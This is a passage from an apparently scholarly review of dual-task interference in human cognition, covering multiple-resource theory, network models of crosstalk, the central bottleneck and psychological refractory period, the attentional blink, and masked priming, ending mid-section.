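If conscious and automatic tasks share the core, the interference from adding a task should depend on how much long-range traffic the task needs, whether or not the person is conscious of it. Suppose two tasks are equally automatic, but one connects distant parts of the brain and the other stays mostly within a small area. The first should interfere more with a conscious task such as an argument. If automatic tasks have their own connections, neither should interfere, however far their signals travel. On the shared-core view, practice should reduce interference only to the extent that it moves the task's traffic off the core or reduces that traffic.

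The interference should also run in both directions, though not necessarily equally, so that arguing impairs driving and driving impairs arguing. In the toy example, only the lower-priority task suffers, so an experimenter would have to repeat the test with each task given priority in turn. Kahneman adds that a task needing little effort may suffer badly when someone is absorbed in another task, while hardly affecting that other task. He made this point partly against Michael Posner, who had concluded that taking in a letter requires no capacity. In experiments with two other colleagues, Posner had found that people responded to a tone just as quickly while they were taking in a letter. Kahneman thought it would be more sensitive to test whether a demanding second task impaired recognition of the letter.

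The prediction about distance is harder to test, because the experimenter needs an estimate of each task's traffic that is independent of the interference. Tasks that involve more of the brain also tend to be more difficult, so a shared pool of effort could produce the same result. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by choosing tasks that require equal effort, as measured by how much the pupils widen when people do each task alone, but that connect regions at different distances. The tasks should interfere equally with an argument if effort is the only limit, whereas the task that connects more distant regions should interfere more if the core is the limit.

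## The view that tasks collide only where they overlap or are scheduled to wait

In 1972 Allport, Antonis and Reynolds asked competent keyboard players to sight-read examination pieces while shadowing prose at 150 words a minute. Shadowing means repeating recorded speech aloud while new words keep arriving. After only a little practice, the players performed the two tasks together as fast and as accurately as separately. This result is surprising if all demanding tasks share one limited channel, because neither the notes nor the words were familiar.

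Allport and colleagues concluded that a complex task depends on several independent, specialised processors. If two tasks need the same processor, "truly simultaneous performance of these two tasks will be impossible" (quoted in Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues, 2014, *Multitasking versus multiplexing*). If they need different processors, they can in principle run in parallel without interference.

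The experiment doesn't rule out a single channel. A pianist can read slightly ahead, and a speaker can lag slightly behind the recording, so a channel that switched quickly between the tasks might have served both. Critics have discounted this and similar demonstrations on methodological grounds. Shaffer's 1975 comparison is more informative about the cause of interference. People learn fairly easily to type a written text while echoing speech, but they find it much harder to read a text aloud while typing from dictation. Both pairs of tasks use the eyes, ears, voice and hands. In the harder pair, however, both tasks need the sounds and spellings of words at the same moment, but for different words. Feng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to crosstalk, which is interference between tasks that use the same representations or pathways for different purposes.

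### From one supply to several

Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, proposed that the mind has several mechanisms, each with its own capacity, instead of Kahneman's single supply of effort. They compared a person doing two tasks to a farmer growing corn and rice with limited land, labour and water. If both crops are short of water, the farmer can grow more corn only by giving up some rice. But if one crop lacks water and the other lacks labour, moving water between them may achieve very little. For the same reason, Navon and Gopher doubted that anyone could measure mental capacity or mental load with a single number.

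They suggested plotting performance on one task against performance on the other while people shift their priorities. The curve shows how much performance on one task falls as the other improves. Gopher, Brickner and Navon, in *Different difficulty manipulations interact differently with task emphasis*, tested this with six men who tracked a moving target while typing letters. Changing the priorities had a large effect on both tasks, so the tasks competed for some resource. The experimenters then made the typing harder, either mentally or physically. Both changes impaired typing, but only the physical one altered the effect of the priorities. This suggests that typing and tracking competed for motor resources more than for general mental resources, although six people are a small sample.

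Christopher Wickens tried to say what the separate resources are. He looked at more than 50 studies of people doing two tasks and asked when making one task harder left the other unharmed. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, describes the four distinctions that came out of this work:

| Dimension | Resources that it separates |
|---|---|
| Stage | Perception and thought; choosing and making a response |
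| Code | Spatial; verbal |
| Sense | Vision; hearing |
| Visual channel | Focal vision, for reading and recognising objects; ambient vision, for orientation and movement |

He chose dimensions that matched known divisions in the brain and that designers could use, for instance when deciding between a spoken and a written warning. A simple version of his model adds a score for the tasks' difficulty to a score for their overlap. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets another point for each dimension on which both tasks need the same resource, so the total runs from 0 to 8.

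An easy drive and a difficult phone argument would score 3 for difficulty. They would get one more point because both involve perception, thought and responses, bringing the total to 4. They would get no points for code or sense, because driving is mainly spatial and visual while the argument is verbal and auditory. If the driver argued by text message instead, both tasks would also need vision, and focal vision in particular, so the total would rise to 6.

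In a driving simulator, people drove on three kinds of road while doing a second task that they heard, saw straight ahead or saw lower down. A slightly modified version of the model accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how much the second task harmed responses to hazards, and 92 per cent of the variation in performance on the second task. The fit was excellent, but there were only nine conditions. The model predicted lane keeping badly. Wickens explains that this version left out ambient vision, which can keep a car in its lane while the driver looks down, and that drivers gave lane keeping priority. Overlap alone therefore could not predict which task would suffer.

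Meyer and Kieras pointed out in 1997 that whenever two tasks interfere unexpectedly, a multiple-resource theorist can propose another resource that they share. The temptation to do so is real, since one later version of the theory distinguishes 17 resources. The theory needs a way to identify shared resources independently of the interference they are supposed to explain.

### Tasks as links in a network

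Petri, Musslick and colleagues, in *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, define a task as a link from a set of inputs to a set of outputs. Naming a colour, for example, links colours to spoken words. Two tasks can conflict in two ways:

- They share an input or an output. Petri and colleagues call this structural dependence.
- They share neither, but a third link joins the input of one to the output of the other. This is functional dependence.

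A network with three inputs and three outputs might have links from input 1 to output 1, from 2 to 2 and from 3 to 3, with each link performing one task. The links share no inputs or outputs, so the network can perform all three tasks at once. Adding a link from input 1 to output 2 gives the network a fourth task, but it can then no longer perform the original three together. When input 1 and output 2 are both active, the new link carries an unintended signal between them, which may conflict with the signal from input 2. The network can still combine the third task with any one of the others, so it can now perform at most two tasks at once.

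In a variant of the Stroop task, a person names the ink colour of a word and also presses a different button for each word. Naming links colour to speech and pressing links the word to the hand, but the two tasks still overlap because people have also learned to read words aloud, which links the word to speech. If the word "green" appears in red ink, attending to the word to press the right button also makes the person more likely to say "green".

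Petri and colleagues tested these rules on 400 small neural networks, each trained on between 4 and 30 tasks. They forced tasks with the same input to share a representation, then calculated the size of the largest set of tasks without conflicts. Accuracy dropped when a network had to perform more tasks than this at once. The rules therefore describe at least some networks that learn their tasks, although the researchers imposed the sharing.

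### Why a bigger brain may not help

If each task conflicts with a fixed number of others on average, the largest set of compatible tasks grows in proportion to the size of the network, so a brain with billions of neurons might have room for many separate tasks. But people rarely get to choose that set. They have to do whatever the situation requires, so it is more useful to ask how many randomly chosen tasks would be compatible.

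Let *q* be the chance that two randomly chosen tasks conflict. A set of *g* tasks contains *g*(*g* − 1)/2 pairs, and every pair has to be compatible. The chance that the whole set works is therefore roughly

(1 − *q*)^(*g*(*g* − 1)/2).

If *q*, the proportion of conflicting pairs, is 0.2, two tasks are compatible 80 per cent of the time, three tasks 51 per cent, five tasks 11 per cent, and ten tasks about once in 23,000 attempts. The formula doesn't include the size of the network, so adding more tasks to the network doesn't improve these odds if *q* stays the same.

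Feng and colleagues found a similarly severe limit in simulations of networks that had to perform between 10 and 1,000 tasks. The network could activate any number of tasks, and optimisation software found the selection that gave the best overall performance. In the main simulations, each input also had links to 20 per cent of the other outputs, and signals along these links were misleading 75 per cent of the time. With 1,000 tasks available, the best selection contained fewer than 30 in a simple linear model and fewer than 14 in a model that accumulated evidence until it reached a threshold for responding. Activating more tasks made performance worse.

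These limits are still higher than the one or two demanding tasks that people can usually do at once. Feng and colleagues expect more realistic networks, with more stages and more possible responses, to have lower limits. They defend the 20 per cent figure by citing two maps of connections between areas of the macaque cortex, which give 15 and 23 per cent. This comparison is loose, because two areas can send fibres to a third without their signals using the same neurons for incompatible purposes.

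*A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (Alon, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) proves a more general result. Consider a network with *n* inputs and *n* outputs, each of which has *d* links. However the links are arranged, there is some set of *n* tasks, no two of which share an input or an output, such that at most 9*n*/√*d* of them can run together. If *d* is 900, this is 30 per cent of the set, and if *d* is 8,100, it is 10 per cent. This limit applies to the worst set of tasks, and some densely linked networks also contain a different set of *n*/2 tasks that can all run together without interference. A brain could likewise be good at combining walking with talking but bad at combining dictation with reading aloud. Alon and colleagues also showed that networks with more layers can suffer greater interference, since each layer gives the routes another place to meet.

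All these results depend on simplifications. Petri, Musslick and colleagues acknowledge in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017), an earlier version of the analysis, that they treat interference as symmetrical and all-or-none. In reality, one task may disturb another only slightly, or without being disturbed in return.

### Why brains share representations

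The brain may use shared representations despite this interference because they make learning faster, as Musslick and Cohen (2021) argue in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*. Suppose a network that can already read words aloud has to learn to press a button for each word. It could reuse its existing representation of words and learn only the link to the buttons. This is quick, but the new task will interfere with naming colours, as in the example above. Or the network could build a second representation of words just for pressing buttons, which takes longer but lets the two tasks run in parallel.

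Shared representations also help a learner to generalise. Nobody sees a bird fly and lay an egg at once, so a child who kept a separate representation for each situation might never connect the two facts. Musslick and Cohen suggest that it is often worth learning a task quickly and doing it alone, because this brings rewards sooner than learning to combine it with other tasks. They cite unpublished experiments in which people also seemed to favour shared representations early in training. Enough practice at doing two tasks together may separate their representations, which would explain why some tasks become automatic.

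This changes the role of deliberate control, the ability to direct one's behaviour towards a goal. Shiffrin and Schneider treated control itself as limited, whereas Musslick and Cohen think it prevents crosstalk by letting only one of the conflicting tasks go ahead. In a lecture described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Crossroads*, Cohen said that blaming control for the limit is like blaming firemen for a fire because they are always at the scene. The analogy is apt if control has no limit of its own, but the simulations cannot establish this because the modellers excluded any such limit from the start.

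### Waiting as a policy

Two tasks can also slow each other down because a person decides to make one wait. Meyer and Kieras built this idea into EPIC (Executive-Process/Interactive Control), a computer model of human performance. EPIC works with production rules, which are if-then instructions such as "if the brake lights ahead come on, press the brake". It can apply any number of rules at once, so it has no central bottleneck, a processing stage that handles only one task at a time. Its main limits are in the senses and the muscles. For example, the eyes can look in only one direction, and two tasks may need the same hand.

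EPIC also uses executive rules to coordinate the tasks. Suppose an experimenter asks someone to name a tone first and then press a button for a light. If the light is easier to judge, the button press may be ready too early, and the executive rules can hold it back until the spoken response is under way. This delay produces a psychological refractory period even though the person could have judged both stimuli at once. A more daring person, or one given no instructions about the order, might hold the response for less time or not at all. On this account, practice and suitable instructions could produce almost perfect time-sharing.

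Salvucci and Taatgen's threaded cognition (2008) explains waiting differently. Each task is a thread that uses several modules, such as vision, memory and the hands. Different modules can work simultaneously, but each can serve only one thread at a time. A thread takes a module when that module is free and releases it when finished, so the model needs no separate executive to decide which thread goes next.

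Suppose recalling a fact takes 300 milliseconds. While a driver tries to remember a date for the argument, the memory module is busy, but vision and the hands remain free for steering. At an unfamiliar junction, the driver may also have to recall which way to turn, which could take up to 300 milliseconds longer than usual. On the daily route, practice has turned the recalled instruction into a rule specific to that junction, so the driver can turn without consulting memory and avoids the delay.

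Threaded cognition still has a central bottleneck, because every task has to use the module that applies production rules. Each use takes about 50 milliseconds, so the resulting delays are usually small. The theory is therefore a compromise between local conflicts and a general limit.

Researchers also disagree about whether people actively manage the waiting. According to the passive queuing account, tasks go through the bottleneck in the order they arrive. Szameitat and Ball (2022), in *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, tested the alternative, that people manage the waiting with executive functions such as inhibition and switching. They asked people to respond to a sound with one hand and a picture with the other, both as quickly as possible. Three groups expected to have weaker executive functions (people with dyslexia, highly neurotic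 people and smokers deprived of nicotine) did worse than their control groups. Three groups expected to have stronger ones (video-gamers, bilinguals and coffee drinkers) did better than theirs. In further experiments, people with a larger working memory also did better.

This is decent evidence that scheduling takes mental work, though the groups had only 10 to 31 people each and earlier research on bilinguals is inconsistent. It is not evidence against a bottleneck, since Szameitat and Ball accept that one exists and argue that managing it adds to the delay. Fischer and Plessow (2015), in *Efficient multitasking*, consider it too simple to ask only whether people process tasks in parallel or one at a time, because the two are not mutually exclusive.

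### Overlap, strategy and consciousness

Neither account gives consciousness a special role. If interference comes from overlap, two fully conscious tasks with separate representations should run together without loss, as sight-reading and shadowing seemed to. Two tasks that need the same representation for different purposes should interfere, even if the person is unaware of both. The distance their signals travel through the brain should not matter, and this is where the overlap account differs most clearly from the idea of a shared core.

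Interference should also depend on how much the tasks conflict. *A Mechanistic Account of Constraints on Control-Dependent Processing* uses simulations to show that shared representations harm performance only to the extent that the tasks sharing them conflict. A driver discussing the road ahead with a passenger might therefore have less interference than one describing a different road, although both conversations use spatial representations. If the interference comes from strategy instead, it should change with instructions, rewards and priorities, even when the stimuli and responses stay the same.

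### A tone and a letter

The main objection is that very different tasks still interfere. Hein, Alink and colleagues (2007), in *Competing Neural Responses for Auditory and Visual Decisions*, played one of three tones and flashed a letter 200 or 800 milliseconds later. Participants had to identify the tone and decide whether the letter was an N. They gave both answers at the end of the trial, without hurrying, so they did not have to prepare two quick movements at once, but they still missed the N more often at the shorter delay. The difference ranged from zero in one participant to 36 percentage points in two others.

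Brain scans showed that the two tasks activated some of the same frontal and parietal regions when done separately. When people missed the letter at the shorter delay, activity in parts of the frontal cortex was lower, and those of the nine participants with larger drops tended to be more impaired. Hein and colleagues concluded that the decisions had competed for the frontal part of the global workspace. The scans are less convincing than the behaviour, because the frontal difference passed only a lenient statistical test and lower activity might be a result of missing the letter instead of its cause.

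Those who deny a general channel can reply that Wickens never claimed that using different senses guarantees perfect time-sharing. In his model, hearing a tone and seeing a letter still draw on common perceptual resources. They can also reply that the participants may have adopted a strategy of prioritizing the tone. Participants identified the tone more accurately when a letter followed than when it came alone, and Hein and colleagues suggest that participants may have paid it more attention.

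A third reply is that the tasks overlapped in memory. Because participants answered at the end of the trial, they had to remember the tone while they judged the letter. Musslick and Cohen describe a model of working memory in which separate sensory networks connect at random to one shared network. The shared network can hold any item, but items from different sensory networks use some of the same units, so they interfere. A tone and a letter could interfere in the same way, even though hearing and vision are separate. The tasks may also have conflicted through functional dependence, in which two tasks with nothing in common interfere through a third task that the person learned years ago.

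These replies are plausible, but together they could explain almost any result. They also bring the two sides closer together, because a memory network that holds items of every kind, all able to disrupt each other, looks much like a global workspace with limited capacity. To make the overlap account testable, researchers have to measure the overlap before they combine the tasks. Petri and colleagues suggest recording the activity pattern for each task alone, then using the similarity between patterns to predict which tasks will conflict. They did this with artificial networks and think it could work with brain recordings.

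Finding that two tasks activate the same region, as Hein and colleagues did, does not show that they use the same neurons, because a region can contain separate groups of neurons for each task. If the patterns of activity within the region were unrelated and the tasks still interfered whatever the instructions, that would be evidence against the overlap account. If the patterns were similar, the shared neurons could equally belong to a workspace. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would need a task that used the same neurons without the person being aware of the task. Interference from that task would suggest that overlap is enough to cause a conflict, even without competition for conscious access.

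## What the second of two tasks waits for

When two stimuli arrive close together and each requires a quick response, people respond late to the second, even if one is a sound and the other a picture. This delay, the psychological refractory period, can last several hundred milliseconds. Many psychologists explain it by a central bottleneck, but they disagree about what the bottleneck limits. If it limits conscious access, people cannot become aware of the second stimulus until they have dealt with the first. If it limits the choice of a response, they may become aware of the second stimulus at once but still have to wait to choose a response. Conscious access and response choice may also depend on a third process.

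A limit on conscious access would not delay the small steering corrections that a driver makes without noticing. A limit on choosing responses might still delay them, because each correction is a response.

### A model with three stages

The best-known version of the bottleneck model, which Harold Pashler did much to develop, divides each task into perception, a central stage that links the stimulus to a response, and movement. Perception and movement can overlap with any stage of the other task, but only one task at a time can be in its central stage.

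Suppose we count time from the first stimulus. The first task leaves its central stage at A1 + B1. The second stimulus appears after an interval, the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), and the person finishes perceiving it at SOA + A2. The second central stage begins at whichever of these two moments is later. Adding B2 and C2 gives the moment of the second response, and subtracting the SOA turns this into a response time counted from the second stimulus:

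RT2 = max(A1 + B1, SOA + A2) + B2 + C2 − SOA.

Suppose stages A, B and C last 100, 200 and 100 milliseconds in both tasks. At an SOA of 50, the second task is ready for its central stage at 150 milliseconds, but the first task occupies the central stage until 300. The second task therefore waits 150 milliseconds, and RT2 is 550. At an SOA of 400, the second task does not wait, and RT2 is 400, the same as for a task done alone.

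The wait can hide extra work, which lets experimenters find out where the bottleneck lies. The table gives RT2 in milliseconds when one stage takes 50 milliseconds longer:

| Change | RT2 at an SOA of 50 | RT2 at an SOA of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 550 | 400 |
| Slower perception of the second stimulus (A2) | 550 | 450 |
| Slower central stage in the second task (B2) | 600 | 450 |
| Slower central stage in the first task (B1) | 600 | 400 |
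| Slower movement in the first task (C1) | 550 | 400 |

At the short SOA, slower perception does not delay the second response because it uses time that the second task would have spent waiting. Kamienkowski and Sigman (2008), in *Delays without Mistakes*, compare this to hurrying along a path that ends in a queue. They regard experiments of this kind as the most convincing behavioural evidence for the model. Pashler and James Johnston used response times in this way in 1989 to argue that the second task waits for its central stage. The model assumes that perception is not subject to interference, which Duncan, Roberge and colleagues (2020) question in *Dual task interference on early perceptual processing*.

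A late second response can occur whether the tasks queue for the central stage or share it. Suppose the stage could serve both at once, each at half speed. At an SOA of 50 milliseconds, the first task would use the stage alone from 100 to 150 milliseconds and share it until 450, and the second task would finish with it at 500. RT2 would again be 550 milliseconds. But the first response would take 550 milliseconds instead of 400, and the two responses would come 50 milliseconds apart instead of 200. An experimenter therefore has to examine both responses to distinguish sharing from queuing.

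### Numbers and tones

In *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*, Sigman and Dehaene (2006) asked 17 people to judge whether a number was above or below 45 and whether a tone was high or low, using a different hand for each task. The stimuli came in an unpredictable order, up to a second apart, and people could respond to either one first. Some numbers appeared as digits and others as words, and some were closer to 45 than others. When a number appeared without a tone, people took 86 milliseconds longer if it was a word and 112 milliseconds longer if it was close to 45. In a 2005 study, they had concluded that writing a number as a word lengthens perception, while closeness to 45 lengthens the central stage.

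If the central stage admits whichever stimulus is ready first, the tone should gain an advantage when the number is spelled out, but not when the number is close to 45, because that difficulty arises only once the number is in the central stage. The results fitted both predictions. The tone normally had to come about 100 milliseconds before the number for people to be equally likely to respond to either first. Spelling out the number shortened this lead by 38 milliseconds, whereas closeness to 45 had no reliable effect. Even when the stimuli appeared simultaneously, people made the two responses within 150 milliseconds of each other in only 0.8 per cent of trials, which is hard to reconcile with equal sharing.

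The first task was also slower when the second followed closely. When people responded to the tone first, that response took 1,142 milliseconds if the number followed within 300 milliseconds and 964 milliseconds if it came later. Sigman and Dehaene attribute the extra time to active control, because people have to prepare for one task and then disengage from it before starting the other. Unequal sharing between the two tasks might also explain it.

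The experiment by Kamienkowski and Sigman makes sharing less likely. Their 16 participants, who had trained extensively, compared the number of dots on a screen with 20 and the pitch of a tone with a fixed reference. The order was again unpredictable, but the first response took equally long at all intervals. The second response was much slower at short intervals but no less accurate. Together, the steady speed of the first response and the preserved accuracy of the second suggest that the second decision starts late and then proceeds normally. Accuracy alone would prove little, since someone who gathers evidence at half speed for twice as long may decide just as well.

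### Late responses and missed letters

In the attentional blink, people miss the second stimulus instead of responding to it late. Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2012) argue in *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period* that the misses and the delays arise at the same central stage. The second stimulus waits in the sensory buffer, and people miss it if its trace fades before that stage becomes free.

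This would explain why earlier studies found that a fainter second stimulus makes a blink more likely but slows the response less at short intervals than at long ones. At short intervals, the extra time needed to perceive the fainter stimulus overlaps with the wait, as in the table above, but its weaker trace is less likely to last until the wait ends.

To produce both effects with the same stimuli, Marti and colleagues played a high or low tone while letters flashed on a screen at ten per second. Participants pressed a button for the tone and then, as quickly as possible, another button if a Y or a Z appeared. The target letter came 100 to 900 milliseconds after the tone. The researchers counted a trial as a blink if the target appeared and the person did not respond to it. Moving the target from 200 to 100 milliseconds after the tone added about 100 milliseconds to the response time, as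 a strict queue would predict. At every interval except the longest, people also missed more targets when they had responded slowly to the tone.

The researchers used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and analysed recordings from ten people. About 270 and 350 milliseconds after a target letter appeared, the brain showed activity that the other letters did not produce, mostly in visual and neighbouring areas. The timing of this activity hardly depended on the tone, and the activity did not differ reliably between late responses and blinks. Two later waves, which normally peaked at about 430 and 550 milliseconds and involved parietal and then frontal areas, were delayed when the tone was close in time and were much weaker on trials with a blink. There were signs that the brain distinguished the target from the other letters even when the person missed it.

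These late waves shifted in time but did not last reliably longer. Sharing would have made them last longer, and Marti and colleagues argue that strategic waiting of the kind Meyer and Kieras proposed would have done so too, because the brain would have had to hold the second response ready. But a sample of ten could easily be too small to detect a modest increase in duration, and the last wave did tend to last longer when people had responded slowly to the tone.

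The experiment links the refractory period and the blink to the same late activity, but it cannot separate seeing the target from choosing a response. When people missed the target, they also chose no button, so the frontal activity missing on those trials could have served either process. The blink may also have several causes, since *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* divides it into components with different neural bases.

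*The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* describes a study by Lien and others in which people classified a tone and then judged whether a word was related to an earlier word. The N400, a brain wave associated with meaning, was smaller and later when the word closely followed the tone. Part of understanding the word therefore seems to have waited too, which would not be expected if the only limit were on choosing responses. Marti and colleagues cite other studies in which the N400 still appeared during both the blink and the refractory period, so the bottleneck may weaken the processing of meaning without stopping it.

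### A router made of spiking neurons

Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010), in *The Brain's Router*, simulated how a brain that processes many stimuli in parallel could end up making one decision at a time. Their model uses spiking neurons, which send brief pulses as real neurons do, and has three main parts:

- Sensory neurons pass activity up through several layers. In the top layer, they excite one another strongly enough to keep information for a while, so this layer serves as the buffer.
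- Router neurons link stimuli to responses, with a separate group for each combination. A group gathers evidence fully only while task-setting neurons, which store the current instruction, are exciting it.
- Motor neurons fire a burst when a router group reaches its threshold. The burst produces the response and triggers inhibition that shuts down the neurons involved in the finished task.

When two stimuli arrive close together, both produce normal activity in the sensory layers. But the two sets of task-setting neurons compete, and the winning set prevents the other from opening its part of the router. Information about the second stimulus must stay in the buffer until the first response is complete. When the researchers cut the connections that activate the task-setting neurons, a stimulus still produced strong sensory activity but no response.

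In this model, the second task waits for a control signal, while the connections that carry its information have spare capacity. Of the five things that two tasks might share, the bottleneck is closest to a scheduler. The modellers built much of this in by hand, adding neurons that suppress the second task until the first response so that the network responds in the instructed order. The simulation shows that competition between instructions can reproduce human delays, but not that a flexible brain has to work this way.

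The router in Zylberberg and colleagues' model handles only a few combinations of stimulus and response, so each can have its own neurons. They suggest that a router able to link any stimulus to any response would need heavily overlapping representations, so two links active at once could produce crosstalk. The bottleneck would then be a way of avoiding local conflicts, much as Musslick and Cohen think of control.

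The simulated network routes stimuli to responses and has no separate mechanism for conscious access. Marti and colleagues link it to consciousness by adding the assumption that people become aware of a stimulus when it enters the central stage. Researchers can test this assumption by removing the choice, asking people what they noticed, or making the first stimulus invisible.

### Taking away the choice

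In *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance*, Szameitat, Vanloo and Müller (2016) compared two groups of people who responded to spoken syllables and pictures of faces. One group chose a button according to the syllable and another according to whether the face was male or female. The other group pressed one button for any syllable and another for any face. The second response was considerably slower than normal in both groups, even though the second group had no choice to make.

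A limit on choosing responses therefore cannot explain every refractory delay. But the result does not establish a limit on conscious access, because Szameitat and colleagues attribute the second group's delay to a separate limit on starting movements. Both groups showed extra activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex when they did the two tasks together. People with more of this activity had smaller delays in the group that had to choose but larger delays in the other group, which is consistent with two different limits. However, the researchers scanned the groups on different scanners, so they could not compare them directly.

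A 2002 experiment by Wong avoids this difficulty. Marti and colleagues report that Wong found people responded late to the second stimulus or missed it, even when they only had to perceive the first. Since they had no first response to choose or start, something about perceiving the first stimulus must have been enough to cause interference.

### A delay that people do not notice

Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008), in *Limits on introspection*, asked people after each trial to estimate how long they had taken to respond. With only one task, the estimates closely followed the real times. When a second task caused a refractory delay, the estimates included none of the delay.

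This is what one would expect if people become aware of the second stimulus only when its central stage begins. In the example with stages of 100, 200 and 100 milliseconds, they would start counting at the beginning of B2 and stop at the end of C2, so they would estimate 300 milliseconds whether the real response time was 550 or 400. In a later experiment from the same laboratory, which Marti and colleagues cite, people also seemed to place the second stimulus close to the end of the first task instead of when it appeared.

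This explanation is hard to reconcile with evidence on perceptual delays. If people started counting at B2, their estimates should not include any extra time spent on A2. But Bratzke and Janczyk (2020), in *Introspection about backward crosstalk in dual-task performance*, point out that Corallo's participants gave longer estimates for numbers written as words, which slow perception. Estimates in other experiments also reflected the extra time people needed to see a degraded stimulus. People may instead infer their response times afterwards from cues such as how difficult the trial felt, and waiting may not feel difficult.

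This blindness to the delay is common but not universal. The refractory delay was 348 milliseconds in both of Bratzke and Janczyk's own experiments, but participants noticed about 110 milliseconds of it in the first and none in the second. *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking* also lists several other replications and a contrary study that asked people to reconstruct the whole trial on a timeline. *Temporal attention causes systematic biases in visual confidence* reports that people who have just identified one target select the next one late, and that their confidence similarly does not take this delay into account. These findings are compatible with delayed awareness, but an unnoticed delay could equally reflect a poor memory for waiting.

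### When the second task affects the first

Hommel found that the second task can affect the first, which the stage model rules out because RT1 in that model depends only on A1, B1 and C1. He showed people a coloured letter and asked them to press a left or right key for its colour, then say "left" or "right" for its identity. They pressed the key faster when it was on the side they were about to name, an effect called backward crosstalk.

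Bratzke and Janczyk had 32 people press a key with the left or right hand to identify a letter as H or S, then press a left or right pedal to identify its colour. The colour appeared 50 or 650 milliseconds after the letter. At the short interval, people took 57 milliseconds longer to press the key when the correct pedal was on the opposite side than when it was on the same side. At the long interval, the side of the pedal made no difference. In a second experiment with 32 other people, the slowdown at the short interval was 35 milliseconds.

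The colour must have begun to activate a foot response before the person had finished responding with a hand. Some defenders of the bottleneck explain this by splitting the central stage in two, so that stimuli can activate possible responses in parallel but people can make only one final selection at a time. Others suppose that activation from the second task directly lengthens the final selection in the first. Both groups accept that people can start to apply an arbitrary rule, such as "red means left", while the second task is supposedly waiting.

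Crosstalk alone does not show whether people are already aware of the colour at this point. If they are not, the rule is working without conscious access, much as unseen numbers can bias people towards one of two buttons. If they are, conscious access can occur before the bottleneck. Crosstalk is better evidence for overlap, because it depends on both tasks using left and right.

The effect also depends on cognitive control. At the short interval in the first experiment, people were 101 milliseconds slower with opposite sides than with matching ones if the previous trial had used matching sides, but only 13 milliseconds slower if it had used opposite sides. People seem to shield the first task more strongly after a conflict, which would be difficult if crosstalk came from fixed connections alone.

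Participants noticed the crosstalk far better than the refractory delay. In the second experiment, they reported 32 of the 35 milliseconds that crosstalk added and none of the 348 milliseconds that the refractory delay added. Bratzke and Janczyk suggest that people are aware of the extra time from crosstalk because it lengthens the central stage itself, whereas the refractory period only postpones that stage.

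### A first stimulus that goes unseen

If the bottleneck limits conscious access, a first stimulus that people do not see should not interfere with the second. Nieuwenstein, Van der Burg and colleagues tested this with the attentional blink in *Temporal constraints on conscious vision* (2009). They showed the letter O for about 8 milliseconds, so faintly that people saw it about half the time, and a second letter 200 to 1,000 milliseconds later. People showed a blink for the second letter only when they saw the O. A clearly visible O caused a blink even when people did not have to do anything with it, which again suggests that a blink does not require choosing a response.

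The O appeared where people were already looking, so attention to that spot might have been necessary too. In *An attentional blink in the absence of spatial attention*, Ophir, Sherman and Lamy (2018) separated attention from awareness. In their first experiment, 18 people watched two streams of letters and had to identify the one letter in a particular colour, such as red. Before that letter, a circle of a different colour, such as green, appeared around a letter in one of the streams. The circle was shown to only one eye, and a changing pattern shown to the other eye often kept people from seeing it. After identifying the letter, they rated how clearly they had seen the circle.

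When the circle came immediately before the target letter, people identified the letter about 64 per cent of the time if they had seen the circle and about 77 per cent if they had not. The difference was no smaller when both appeared in the same stream, so the circle had probably not drawn attention to its location. People who saw the circle did better when the letter came about three-quarters of a second later, but the interval made no difference for people who missed it. Ophir and colleagues found the same dependence on awareness in a second experiment that used brief displays instead of the changing pattern. In a third, the first stimulus had the target's colour and so attracted attention. It still caused no blink when people missed it, but the blink was deeper when they saw it.

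Both studies sorted trials by what people reported, so awareness itself may not have caused the blink. A general lapse of attention probably doesn't explain it, because a lapse would have impaired performance at every interval. But on some trials the first stimulus may have evoked a stronger brain response, which could have both made people aware of that stimulus and interfered with the second.

The absence of a blink is also weaker evidence than the absence of a delay. In the stage model, an unseen stimulus that occupied the central stage for only 50 milliseconds could delay a second task slightly, but not long enough for the second stimulus's trace to fade. Participants in Ophir's experiments identified the letter without time pressure, so such a short delay would not have shown up. A better test would follow the kind of unseen number that biases people towards a button with a second task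 that required a fast response. A delay would mean that stimuli can occupy the central stage without conscious access.

Ophir and colleagues raise a further possibility, that storing the first stimulus in working memory for the later report impairs the second task. If conscious access is defined as availability for report, this storage may be part of access rather than an alternative to it. But if storage causes the impairment, the argument might hardly be interrupted when a driver briefly becomes aware of a brake light, reacts and forgets it within a second.

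## Whether unseen stimuli and implicit learning suffer when attention is busy

In Ophir and colleagues' experiments, people could still identify a letter that followed a circle they had not seen. But a demanding conscious task might weaken the processing of an unseen stimulus. If it does, the two must depend on something in common. This is a more direct test than adding a conversation to a drive, because drivers may be conscious of parts of the drive, whereas the processing tested here stays outside awareness throughout.

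### How an unseen number affects a response

Most of the evidence comes from masked priming, the influence of a briefly shown, unseen stimulus on the response to a later visible one. Several experiments use the task described earlier, in which people press one of two buttons to say whether a number is above or below 5. An unseen number (the prime) flashes for about 30 milliseconds between two patterns that hide it, about a tenth of a second before each visible number (the target). People respond faster to a 1 after an unseen 4, which calls for the same button, than after an unseen 6. Priming is measured as this difference in response time, which is often only 10 to 20 milliseconds.

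To check that the primes were invisible, the experimenter later tells people about them and asks them to judge the primes directly. A common measure of their success is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

Here the hit rate is how often people answer "above 5" when the prime was above 5, and the false-alarm rate is how often they give that answer when the prime was below 5. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve. If people are guessing, the two rates are equal on average and *d′* is about zero.

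### Attention at the right moment

Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002), in *Unconscious Masked Priming Depends on Temporal Attention*, varied how well people could predict when the target would appear. They ran three experiments with 12 people each:

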